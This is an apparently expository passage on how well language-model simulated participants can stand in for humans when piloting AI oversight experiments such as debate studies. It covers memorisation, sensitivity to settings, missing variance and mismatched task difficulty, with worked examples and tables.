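Tuning the models on the pilot made the simulated samples look much better. More than 80 per cent of their vaccination rates fell within sampling error of the human ones. But the models had copied the pilot, including its errors, so they underestimated the effect of the payment in Sweden just as the pilot had.

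The Ghana pilot had only ten or eleven villages in each condition, and chance differences between villages obscured the treatment effects, so the high cash incentive appeared to reduce vaccination. The prompts named each participant's village, and the models tuned on the pilot learned which villages had high vaccination rates but made little use of the treatment descriptions. Village identity explained 96 to 99 per cent of the variation in their predictions. What they had learned about those villages was useless for villages outside the pilot, where most of the predicted effects shrank.

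Batistoni and colleagues compared these forecasts with a forecast of no effect for any treatment. The no-effect forecast had a typical error of 2.3 points in Sweden, against 2.3 to 3.0 for the models tuned on the pilot alone, and 10.2 points in Ghana, against 6.1 to 13.3. These differences mean little, because sampling error in the human estimates could by itself produce an apparent error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The trials therefore give no evidence that the tuned models could predict the treatment effects, though they don't rule it out.

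The models did have some success at predicting individuals. In Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccines, models tuned only on the pilot reduced squared prediction error by 15 to 17 per cent compared with a forecast that gave everyone in a condition the same probability. A logistic regression on four attitude questions did just as well. In 72 comparisons between a tuned model and a regression fitted to the same data, the model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times. Combining the models' predictions with the small human sample improved precision by at most the equivalent of adding 15 per cent more people, and the regression nearly matched that gain.

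Suppose a team runs its debate study on 50 people, fine-tunes a model on their answers, and then uses it to simulate 5,000 more. The simulated judges could match human accuracy in each condition and produce convincing transcripts. Yet the simulated benefit of debate could be little more than the noisy estimate from the original 50 people, and the sample of 5,000 would make it look precise. Batistoni and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate simulated participants by how well they predict the effect being studied, not by how closely they resemble people.

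The Ghanaian vaccination results probably understate how well simulated raters would do in oversight research. Getting vaccinated takes a trip to a clinic, and whether people go depends on much that no prompt contains. A judge in a debate study reads text and picks an answer, which is closer to the survey experiments on which GPT-4 did well. However, a simulation could copy a noisy pilot whatever outcome the study measures.

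### Has the model already read the results?

A model that has read a published study may recall its result instead of predicting it, which researchers call memorisation. This makes tests on published experiments overstate the value of a simulated pilot, because a planned study has no results to recall.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's success in survey experiments. The correlations remained high when Ashokkumar and colleagues looked only at studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the model's training cutoff.

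Memorization of the published results is harder to rule out in the vaccination trials. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, the same as the published estimate from the whole sample, while the effect in the held-out data was 4.7 points. Among the models tested as released, only Qwen3 32B put the Ghanaian treatments in the published order. Both models finished training after the trials were published, and outsiders can't inspect their training data.

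A model trained on a study won't necessarily reproduce its results, though. Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish trial in OLMo 2's public training data, but OLMo 2 still failed to reproduce the trial's results.

Even when a study is new, a model may repeat the results of similar studies. For example, a model asked to simulate a debate experiment may have read several papers in which debate beat consultancy by about ten points. If its simulated judges also show a ten-point benefit, the team can't easily tell whether the judges responded to the team's questions and transcripts or the model repeated the usual finding. That finding may be a sensible forecast, but the team could have taken it from the papers, and a simulation that repeats it adds no evidence about whether this particular design works.

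### When participants discuss, read and edit

Oversight experiments often involve an exchange, unlike most of the survey experiments in the GPT-4 study. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could simulate people discussing a decision. They repeated experiments by Kertzer and colleagues on three biases in foreign policy. Participants chose between risky options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate, or evaluated a peace proposal from their own side or an adversary. Some decided alone, some talked as equals in an online chatroom, and some advised a leader who made the final choice.

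The simulated participants had personas built from real respondents' survey answers. When they decided alone, their results matched the human results on all three biases, in direction and in whether the effect was statistically significant. In groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulations can help identify treatments worth testing on human groups.

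This is a modest test of that conclusion. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11 per cent of the time, and the six comparisons involve only three biases. The biases are also well known. The choice between lives saved and lives lost is based on a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that many textbooks describe, and the study by Kertzer and colleagues appeared in 2022, before GPT-4o's training ended. A good result on such material is weaker evidence of how well simulations would predict the effects of a new way of presenting AI arguments to a judge. Still, the effects persisted in the simulations after a group discussion, which was not guaranteed.

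The study closest to human feedback, Gröner and Chiou's *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, gave a less encouraging result. Its simulated pilot also shaped the human experiment. The study tested ways for an AI system to learn a person's writing preferences. The system summarised an article for a given audience, such as young children, and the participant edited the summary until it suited them. One version of the system then received the participant's last five edits as examples, another kept a running list of the preferences it had inferred, and a third learned nothing.

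GPT-4o played the participants first. Both learning versions beat the third version after a single article, then stopped improving. After seeing this plateau, Gröner and Chiou cut the human experiment from 20 articles per person to ten and from four audiences to two.

With people, the version with the running list improved between the first article and the last, but the version that used past edits as examples showed no significant improvement. If the running list's improvement was gradual, ten articles may have been too few to show all of it. The improvement may also not reflect better summaries, because everyone in that condition seemed to just delete sentences and rephrase very little, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue.

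The edited texts differed too. The simulated participants' versions of summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the human versions averaged 88. The simulated versions also used a less varied vocabulary and were easier to read.

None of this is firm evidence about the two learning methods. Of 76 people recruited, only 30 remained after the researchers removed those who dropped out, rushed or left the first summary unedited. That left between eight and 13 people in each of the three groups. Exclusions were highest in the running-list condition, and Gröner and Chiou suspect its longer loading times were the cause. The pilot could not have revealed such a problem, because simulated participants don't wait for pages to load.

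### How far the result depends on the settings

Gröner and Chiou first asked their simulated participants whether a summary needed editing. When they left this question out, GPT-4o rewrote summaries too readily and every version of the system looked worse. Building a simulated rater involves many small choices like this one, and researchers rarely have a strong reason to choose one way or the other.

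Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. He simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether they believe the world is just and one on their gut feelings towards black and white Americans. He did this in 252 ways, varying the model, how much demographic information it received, and whether it answered the questions one at a time or together. He also varied either the amount of reasoning the model did or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

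The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The most accurate setup, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but the correlation fell to −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and to zero at a temperature of 0.5. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the whole range, because simulations at a temperature of zero, where a model's answers vary least, covered the same range.

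No setup was generally good either, because a simulation that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. For example, simulations that ranked people better on belief in a just world were slightly worse at estimating the relationship between the two scales.

The human benchmark was also uncertain. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, almost the same as the simulations' 0.26. So on this measure the average simulation was about as good as a sample of some 40 people, which is larger than many pilots. But a researcher runs only one or a few setups and can't know beforehand whether they are among the good ones. The setup that most often beat the human half used a small GPT-5 model and gave it no demographic information, so it wasn't simulating different people.

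Cummins then re-examined a well-known 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships between Americans' survey answers. Across 66 alternative setups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have called the simulation a close match or a poor one depending on the setup.

In a simulated pilot, this freedom favours whatever the team already believes. If the first run shows no benefit from debate, someone may suggest giving the judges richer personas or trying another model, and each change is easy to defend. If the first run shows the expected benefit, nobody looks for faults in the prompt. The team then plans the human study around an effect size that partly reflects when it stopped adjusting the simulation. Preregistering the human study doesn't help, because the team makes these adjustments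 before it registers. Researchers also have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people, as Hullman and colleagues point out.

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the newest models in Cummins's comparison were small versions of GPT-5 from August 2025. Ashokkumar and colleagues found high correlations with prominent open-weight models as well as with GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues also checked the direction of effects using several frontier models without personas.

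Newer models may well do better. In the study by Lippert and colleagues, GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at only 0.07 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's. But a larger model is not always a better simulator. In the vaccination trials, the released 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had a typical error of 23.5 points on the Swedish effects and 44.5 on the Ghanaian ones. The seven-billion-parameter version had errors of 2.3 and 7.6, largely because it predicted hardly any effects. A simulator can also change after a team has checked it against human data. Spotify warns that providers update and replace their models, so a correction that works today may fail six months later on a model with the same name.

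## How does the spread of simulated answers differ from the spread of human answers?

Simulated raters can give the right average answer but vary far less than people do, or vary in the wrong ways. The spread of answers helps determine how many people a study needs, and the source of that spread determines what kind of data would help. If raters disagree because some are harsher than others, the team needs more raters. If each rater is inconsistent from one day to the next, asking the same raters again would also help.

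### Where the variation comes from

Suppose every rater scores the same set of AI answers twice, a few weeks apart. The score that rater *i* gives to task *j* on occasion *k* is

Yᵢⱼₖ = m + rᵢ + tⱼ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

The overall average is *m*. A generous rater has a high *r*, and a task that everyone scores highly has a high *t*. Rater-by-task disagreement, *d*, is one rater's reaction to one task, such as a biologist marking down a biology answer whose error everyone else missed. The last term, *e*, is how much a rater's score varies when they repeat the same task. If these terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

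Here are some invented scores out of ten from two people, Ann and Ben, and from two simulated raters built to imitate them.

| Rater and task | Person, first time | Person, second time | Simulated, first time | Simulated, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, answer 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ann, answer 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben, answer 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben, answer 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both sets of scores have a mean of 6 and a variance of 10, but the variance has different sources.

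| Source of variance | People | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between raters | 4 | 1 |
| Differences between tasks | 1 | 9 |
| Rater-by-task disagreement | 1 | 0 |
| Inconsistency on repetition | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The real Ann gives much higher scores than the real Ben, and both are inconsistent. The simulated Ann and Ben repeat their scores exactly, and both rate answer 1 six points above answer 2, while the real pair put the gap at two points on average. The intraclass correlation for raters is 0.4 among the people and 0.1 in the simulation. A team that checked only the mean and the total variance would miss these differences, because both figures match.

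Most surveys ask each person each question once. The spread of answers to a question therefore combines stable differences between people, disagreements between people that depend on the task, and inconsistency in each person's own answers. Researchers need more data to separate these.

### Why 200 personas are not 200 people

Personas that run on the same model share its errors. If the model overrates long answers, it will probably do so when playing a nurse, a farmer or a student. Suppose each simulated rater's error on a task has a part that all the personas share and a part of its own. When a team averages *n* personas, only the second part shrinks:

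variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / n

Suppose all personas share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 25 personas is then typically off by 0.54 points, and the average of 200 by 0.50. Without the shared error, those figures would be 0.20 and 0.07. In this example, 200 personas are only as informative as about five raters whose errors are equally large but independent.

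Shared errors can be large. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one person: their country, nine details of their circumstances, and how much they cared about 21 values, such as following rules or protecting nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

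GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" to a question about interest in politics 89 per cent of the time, while 33 per cent of the real people did. A fifth of the people said they were not interested at all, but almost no persona did. Across the 15 questions, Gemini's average answer was off by 0.44 human standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. The average of three randomly chosen people would typically be about as close. Adding another 14,000 personas would not have reduced these errors. Comparing the results with a second model's would have revealed little of the problem, because both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions.

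Raising the model's temperature doesn't make the raters more independent either; it only makes their answers less consistent. If a team runs one prompt without a persona 200 times, all 200 "raters" have the same expected score on any given task, so there are no stable differences between raters and no rater-by-task disagreement, whatever the temperature. The team could raise the temperature until the total spread matched that of a human sample, but all the spread among its raters would be noise.

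### How much variation is missing?

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt the personas of American survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones. The distribution of the simulated answers also shifted with small changes to the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023.

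That model is long out of date, but Suchecki and Florès found a similar problem in October 2026. Their design shows where the variation is missing. They used a regression to predict each answer from the 31 facts in the persona, then split the variance into the part the facts predicted and the rest. The table shows averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of the human answers set to 1.

| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
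|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Everything else | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's answers have 87 per cent as much total variance as human answers, but they depend mostly on the listed facts. People who match on all of those facts still disagree a great deal.

Some of the remaining variation in human answers is inconsistency, which the survey could not measure because it asked each question only once. Suchecki and Florès calculated that inconsistency would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to explain why people were so much less predictable than GPT-5-mini. That share seems too high for ordinary survey questions.

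They also ran GPT-5-mini three times on 1,000 of the personas. Variation between runs came to 0.098 on the same scale, about two thirds of the model's "everything else". The remaining 0.05 or so is stable differences that the persona doesn't predict. If inconsistency accounted for 0.3 of the human variance, stable differences of this kind would account for about 0.5 in people, ten times as much as in the model. The simulated raters would then also be too consistent, with a third of the human noise.

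Rater-by-task disagreement is harder to assess, but correlations between answers to different questions give some evidence of it. If people differed only in how generous they are overall, one number per person would predict all their answers. Suchecki and Florès estimated that describing the answers to the 15 questions would take nearly ten independent patterns for people and about five for each model. Simulated people are therefore more uniform across topics, and much of what they answer can be predicted from a few of their answers. Some of this gap may come from people answering inconsistently, which also weakens the correlations.

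Simulated employees in the Lithuanian workplace survey also used less of the scale within a single questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the items, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee.

These figures come from surveys of attitudes and working life. Judges in a debate study look for a correct answer, so each source of variance could be quite different in size than in the surveys.

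### Differences between groups

Simulated raters can exaggerate the differences between groups, even though they vary too little as individuals. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to overstate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. They report in their overview of the research, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, that digital twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

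*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others. They rarely identified which groups differed most. Predicting the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' separate answers for each group. Different models also distorted the same group's answers in different ways.

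The results of Suchecki and Florès suggest why the direction varies. When the persona included a value close in meaning to the question, the models relied on it heavily. For example, one question was whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, and the personas included how much the person cared about following rules. On that question, the persona accounted for more than five times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's answers, and this variance was larger than the total variance among people. The persona included nothing as closely related to interest in politics, and on that question it accounted for only a quarter as much variance as it did in people.

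A model sometimes gets the size of a group difference about right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a simulated employee at a time. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44.

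A team studying whether experts and novices respond differently to debate can't assume that a simulation errs in a known direction. If the persona description includes "has no scientific training" and the task is to judge scientific claims, the model may base its answers almost entirely on that phrase.

### Why are the answers so narrow?

Many researchers suspect that training on human preferences teaches a model to give the most acceptable answer instead of the range of answers a population would give. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by Kirk and colleagues in which this training made a model's outputs much less diverse than training on example responses did. According to the notes in *AI-generated survey data*, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback also lost diversity of opinion. This is good evidence that preference training can narrow a model's outputs,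 but Suchecki and Florès caution that it doesn't prove the training narrowed the answers in their own study, which didn't compare models with and without it.

The explanation that models stereotype personas has more direct support, because Suchecki and Florès tested it experimentally. For each question, they removed the three persona facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. More than half of the answers changed, compared with 30 per cent when they reran the same prompt. The variance fell by about 30 per cent, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 per cent.

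The simulated answers became more alike when the personas contained less information, because most of their variation came from the persona. People's opinions don't depend on how much a researcher knows about them in this way. A pilot with one-line personas will therefore probably show even less variation than these studies found. Stereotyping explains why simulated people differ in the wrong ways, but not why so little variation remains once the persona is taken into account.

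Simulated raters may also agree because they are unusually accurate, though accuracy can't explain agreement on questions that have no correct answer. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, whom Suchecki and Florès cite, found that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to several nuanced social science questions. They called this a "correct answer" effect, but many such questions don't have one.

When a task has a correct answer, simulated answers can vary less than human ones simply because the model is more accurate. If the team scores correct judgements 1 and incorrect ones 0, and a share *p* is correct, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right 41 per cent of the time before any debate and GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time, which gives variances of 0.24 and 0.13. A simulated rater as accurate as GPT-5.2 would therefore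 produce about half the human variance even without stereotyping. A persona might lower the model's accuracy, but the effect of accuracy on the spread probably still matters more in oversight research than in opinion surveys.

The format of the question can also narrow the spread. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that much of the narrowness comes from asking a model directly for a number. When they asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a simulated customer was to buy a product, it usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most real customers had answered 4 or 5.

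### Turning written answers into ratings

Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, had the model write a short reply instead, such as "I'd probably buy it". A second model turned the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The more similar the reply was to a statement, the more probability that rating received:

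probability of a rating ∝ its similarity − the lowest of the five similarities

They also added a small adjustment and averaged the results over six sets of reference statements. This gave each simulated customer a probability for each of the five ratings instead of a single number.

The test of the method used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human responses. The similarity score was 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human ratings, so identical distributions score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.26 when it gave numbers directly and 0.88 with the new method. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 0.39 to 0.80. Having the model convert its own written reply into one number also helped, but less, with scores of 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Gemini.

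This restores the total spread of answers to a question, but much of the spread comes from the conversion. Suppose every simulated customer writes the same sentence, and the conversion gives 20 per cent probability to a 3 and 40 per cent each to a 4 and a 5. The panel will look just like a human panel with those percentages, but all of its variance will be inconsistency, in the sense used for Ann and Ben, because its members don't differ from one another.

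When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompts, the distribution score rose to 0.91, even though the simulated customers were now identical and none of the spread could come from differences between them. But the simulation became much worse at predicting which products people preferred. Its correlation with the human product ratings fell from 92 to 50 per cent of the highest value that the noise in the human data allowed.

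The method also exaggerated the differences between products, which correspond to tasks in a human feedback study. The average human ratings of the products were all close to 4, while the simulated averages were much further apart. Because Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, they don't know how well the method would work on other surveys.

A simpler approach is to ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, much as Bang and colleagues did. A good forecast would restore the total spread for one question, but the team would still learn nothing about the stable differences between raters. If the model forecasts that 30 per cent of raters will reject each of ten answers, the team doesn't know whether the same people reject all ten.

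### Building more varied people

A team can also try to make its personas more diverse. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested this in a survey about plant-based meat, run in three weekly waves. They compared 21 datasets simulated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three human samples, for a total of 11,648 observations. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on their research centre's blog, summarises the results.

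Samples of simulated respondents generated in one batch from a single prompt passed 59 per cent of the checks for consistency between waves. Samples expanded from a diverse set of personas passed 86 per cent, almost the same as the 87 per cent for people. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 50 per cent in nearly every simulated condition. The varied personas made the simulation's results much more repeatable but did far less to bring them closer to human answers. If a team repeats its simulated pilot and gets the same spread of answers, it has therefore not shown that people would produce that spread.

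Researchers can also write only limited variety into a prompt. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* points out that they choose this variation deliberately, so it leaves out effects that nobody foresaw. A pilot can include judges who distrust technology if someone thinks to describe them, but it will still lack judges who misread the confidence scale for a reason the team never considered.

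Digital twins could do better, because they start from real people's records instead of a researcher's guesses. They aim to capture stable differences between raters and, with enough detail, each person's reactions to particular tasks. Hullman and colleagues describe twins that were 85 per cent as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as those people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. In another study of behavioural economics experiments, the figure was 88 per cent.

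*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a much larger test, covering 19 studies. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers and had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. Richer records helped show how people differed from one another but did not recover their exact answers.

Twins can be highly accurate even when their answers correlate weakly with those of the people they simulate. Suppose 80 per cent of people give the same answer to a question, and people repeat their own answers 85 per cent of the time. A twin that always gives the common answer is right 80 per cent of the time, which makes it 94 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but it provides no information about who differs from whom. A team that builds twins to learn how much raters vary should therefore look at the correlation rather than the accuracy.

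Suchecki and Florès found that the models don't make full use of the facts they have. The personas' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they described, while a regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 from the same facts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried telling the models to avoid the usual biases and showing them real employees' answers as examples, but neither closed the gap. Their best model was only as lifelike overall as a statistical model trained on other employees' answers, with no language model involved. More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Suchecki and Florès cite Pew's finding that digital twins matched people about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

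### Adding noise on purpose

AlpacaFarm, a tool that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023, simulated the people who compare pairs of AI responses to produce training data. The researchers built 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models and prompts, then randomly reversed a quarter of the annotators' preferences.

AlpacaFarm tested whether simulated annotators could reproduce a known problem in training on human feedback. After a certain point, the model's score on the learned measure of quality keeps rising while people start to like its responses less. The noisy annotators reproduced this decline, but a single GPT-4 annotator without added noise did not. The missing variation therefore changed the experiment's result, and crude noise was enough to restore the human pattern.

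Random reversals restore inconsistency but not lasting differences in preference. Two annotators who otherwise always agreed would now agree 62.5 per cent of the time, yet their underlying preferences would still be the same. The different models and prompts may add some stable differences, but these may not resemble the differences between people. A person who likes short answers will choose them again next week, while a random reversal will usually disappear when the team asks again. A pilot that relies on this noise could therefore lead the team to expect repeated ratings to settle disagreements that would persist among people.

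## Are tasks that are hard for a model also hard for people?

A debate study needs tasks of medium difficulty, where judges still make mistakes after consultancy but can follow the arguments well enough to correct those mistakes. Simulated raters seem like a cheap way to find such tasks.

Suppose a team picks questions that simulated raters get right 60 per cent of the time after consultancy. It expects debate to correct a quarter of the mistakes, which would raise accuracy to 70 per cent. It therefore recruits 360 people per condition, each judging one question, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the ten-point gain. But people are right 90 per cent of the time after consultancy. If debate still corrects a quarter of the mistakes, their accuracy rises to only 92.5 per cent. The team has about a 22 per cent chance of detecting that gain, and would need about 2,000 people per condition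 to have an 80 per cent chance.

It is fine for people to be at chance before they get any help, because that leaves the most room for improvement, but it is a problem if they are still at chance afterwards. Average accuracy can hide this problem. If judges all know the answer to half of the two-option questions and guess on the rest under every protocol, their accuracy is 75 per cent, which looks ideal, but debate can't make a difference on any question.

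### Do models and people fail the same questions?

Exam boards similarly need to know how hard a question is before they use it, and they usually find out by trying it on hundreds of students. Several research teams have tested whether language models could replace the students in these trials.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on about 4,200 exam questions that students had already answered. It treated the models like a class of students, estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, and compared that with its difficulty for people. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between difficulty for models and for people was 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam, about 0.3 on two tests of English, and 0.39 on the maths section of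 the SAT, a US college admissions test.

The medical figure is so low partly because the models made few mistakes. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70 per cent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. In the SAT maths test, the share was 32 per cent. Almost no questions were easy for students but answered incorrectly by most models.

The most obvious way to use a simulated pilot is to drop the questions that nearly every simulated rater gets right. If simulated raters performed like these models on the medical exam, the team would drop most of the questions that people find hardest.

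Earlier studies found similar correlations. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Park and colleagues simulated groups of students with models of different sizes and families, and the resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.35 with real students' results on a database course. Dueñas and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 exam questions with increasing amounts of information removed, and one measure based on its performance correlated at about 0.29 with the questions' difficulty for people.

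A team could instead ask a model how hard a question would be for people. This worked somewhat better for Li and colleagues, but not well. The average rank correlation was 0.28 across models and exams, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. GPT-5 reached only 0.34, or 0.47 when the researchers averaged its estimates over several descriptions of the student. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national secondary school exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty. Mentioning students' backgrounds in the prompt changed the ratings little and inconsistently.

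### Telling a model to know less

Simulated raters have personas, but a short persona instruction doesn't seem to be enough to make a model fail where a person would. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5 fell from 94.6 to 93.9 per cent, and GPT-4o rose from 95.2 to 96.0.

Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to work out what a weak student is like. A much more specific description can help a lot. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 pupils had answered. The problems call for five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and each simulated pupil's prompt stated which skills that pupil had and lacked. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode,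 the rank correlation between simulated and human difficulty was 0.24 without these descriptions and 0.86 when the researchers assigned the skills at random.

Even so, a team can't identify the tasks in the middle band from a good ranking alone, because that depends on how many people get each task right. Gemini's success rate was 44 percentage points higher than the pupils' without skill descriptions and 16 points lower with random skills. It came within five points only when Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated pupils the same mix of skills as the real ones, a mix they had estimated from the real pupils' answers to the same 15 problems. A team planning a new study wouldn't have those answers.

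Choosing a model is also difficult. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models that are worse at maths often simulate struggling students better. Zhou and colleagues report that that paper's simulated classes, with four achievement levels in realistic proportions, reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with difficulty on a US national maths test. But a weak model can't simulate a strong student. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 27B that it had all five skills, it scored only about as well as an average pupil. Giving it random skill descriptions made its ranking of the problems worse.

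These successes are in school maths, where teachers can list the skills a problem requires. Listing what a person needs to know to judge a debate about surgery would be much harder, and the list would also have to cover how they react to a confident argument for the wrong side.

Difficulty for a model has to correlate very strongly with difficulty for people before it can reliably identify tasks that people find moderately hard. Suppose both kinds of difficulty follow a normal distribution, and a team keeps the middle half of its tasks according to the model. With a correlation of 0.39, the SAT maths figure, about 53 per cent of those tasks are also in the middle half for people, compared with 50 per cent if the team picked tasks at random. With a correlation of 0.86, the share is about 73 per cent. A weak correlation is more useful for telling very easy tasks from very hard ones, but the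 tasks that are moderately hard for a model still include many that are very easy or very hard for people.

### When people and models judge debates

Exam questions test what someone knows, while a judge in a debate study also has to weigh arguments. A few oversight experiments have used both human and model judges, which allows a more direct comparison.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues asked human and model judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. AI debaters and consultants could read the stories and show the judges verified quotations. Without this help, people answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and model judges 48 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

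Khan and colleagues used model judges to test whether weaker models could supervise stronger ones, not to imitate people. The table shows their results alongside those of Rahman and colleagues, who used both ordinary model judges and judges with personas. All figures are percentages of correct judgements or differences in percentage points.

| Study and judge | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
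|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, people | 78 | 88 | 10 |
| Khan, model judges | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| Rahman, people | 60.0 | 70.1 | 10.1 |
| Rahman, Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 51.7 | 70.7 | 19.0 |
| Rahman, GPT-4o without a persona | above 50.8 | 69.8 | below 19.0 |
| Rahman, GPT-4o with personas | above 59.5 | 78.5 | below 19.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report the size of the gap for Qwen, which was the largest of any judge, and that debate also beat consultancy for GPT-4o. The limits in the last two rows follow from those results.

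If Khan and colleagues had used their model judges to pilot the human study, they would have correctly predicted that debate beats consultancy. But they would have expected more than twice the real benefit, and so recruited too few people. They would also have misjudged how hard the questions were for people. Model judges answered 54 per cent correctly after consultancy, so the questions would have seemed almost too hard, and the team might have replaced some with easier ones. People already answered 78 per cent correctly after consultancy, so easier questions would have left even fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

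Debate removed 48 per cent of the mistakes that consultancy left among the model judges, and 45 per cent among people. The model judges therefore gained 22 points and people ten mostly because consultancy had left the models with more mistakes. The two shares are not always this close, so they can't be relied on to convert simulated effects into human ones. Accuracy figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people made 25 per cent fewer mistakes after debate than after consultancy, while Qwen made 39 per cent fewer.

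People may also have scored close to the ceiling in the study by Khan and colleagues. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89 per cent on a similar set of questions, though Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the questions they had selected. They also selected their judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 whose answers agreed best with other judges' and who explained their decisions well. People recruited online without such a filter might find the same questions harder.

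It is hard to predict whether people or models will do better. People beat the model judges on the hidden stories, where neither could rely on prior knowledge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known technology, GPT-5.2 did far better than people from the start. A simulated pilot could therefore make the tasks look too hard in one study and too easy in another.

### The persona judges of Rahman and colleagues

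The persona judges are the most similar of these to the simulated raters in a pilot. Rahman and colleagues gave each one a real participant's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. The persona judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew their persona, and 77.3 per cent when the debaters didn't, as in the human study. The participants they were modelled on were right 70.1 per cent of the time.

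Rahman and colleagues present this higher accuracy as a reason to consider such judges for supervising AI. In a pilot it is a fault, because the simulated raters make about a quarter fewer mistakes than the people they stand for. Without personas, GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent, almost exactly the human figure, so adding them moved its accuracy further from that of human raters.

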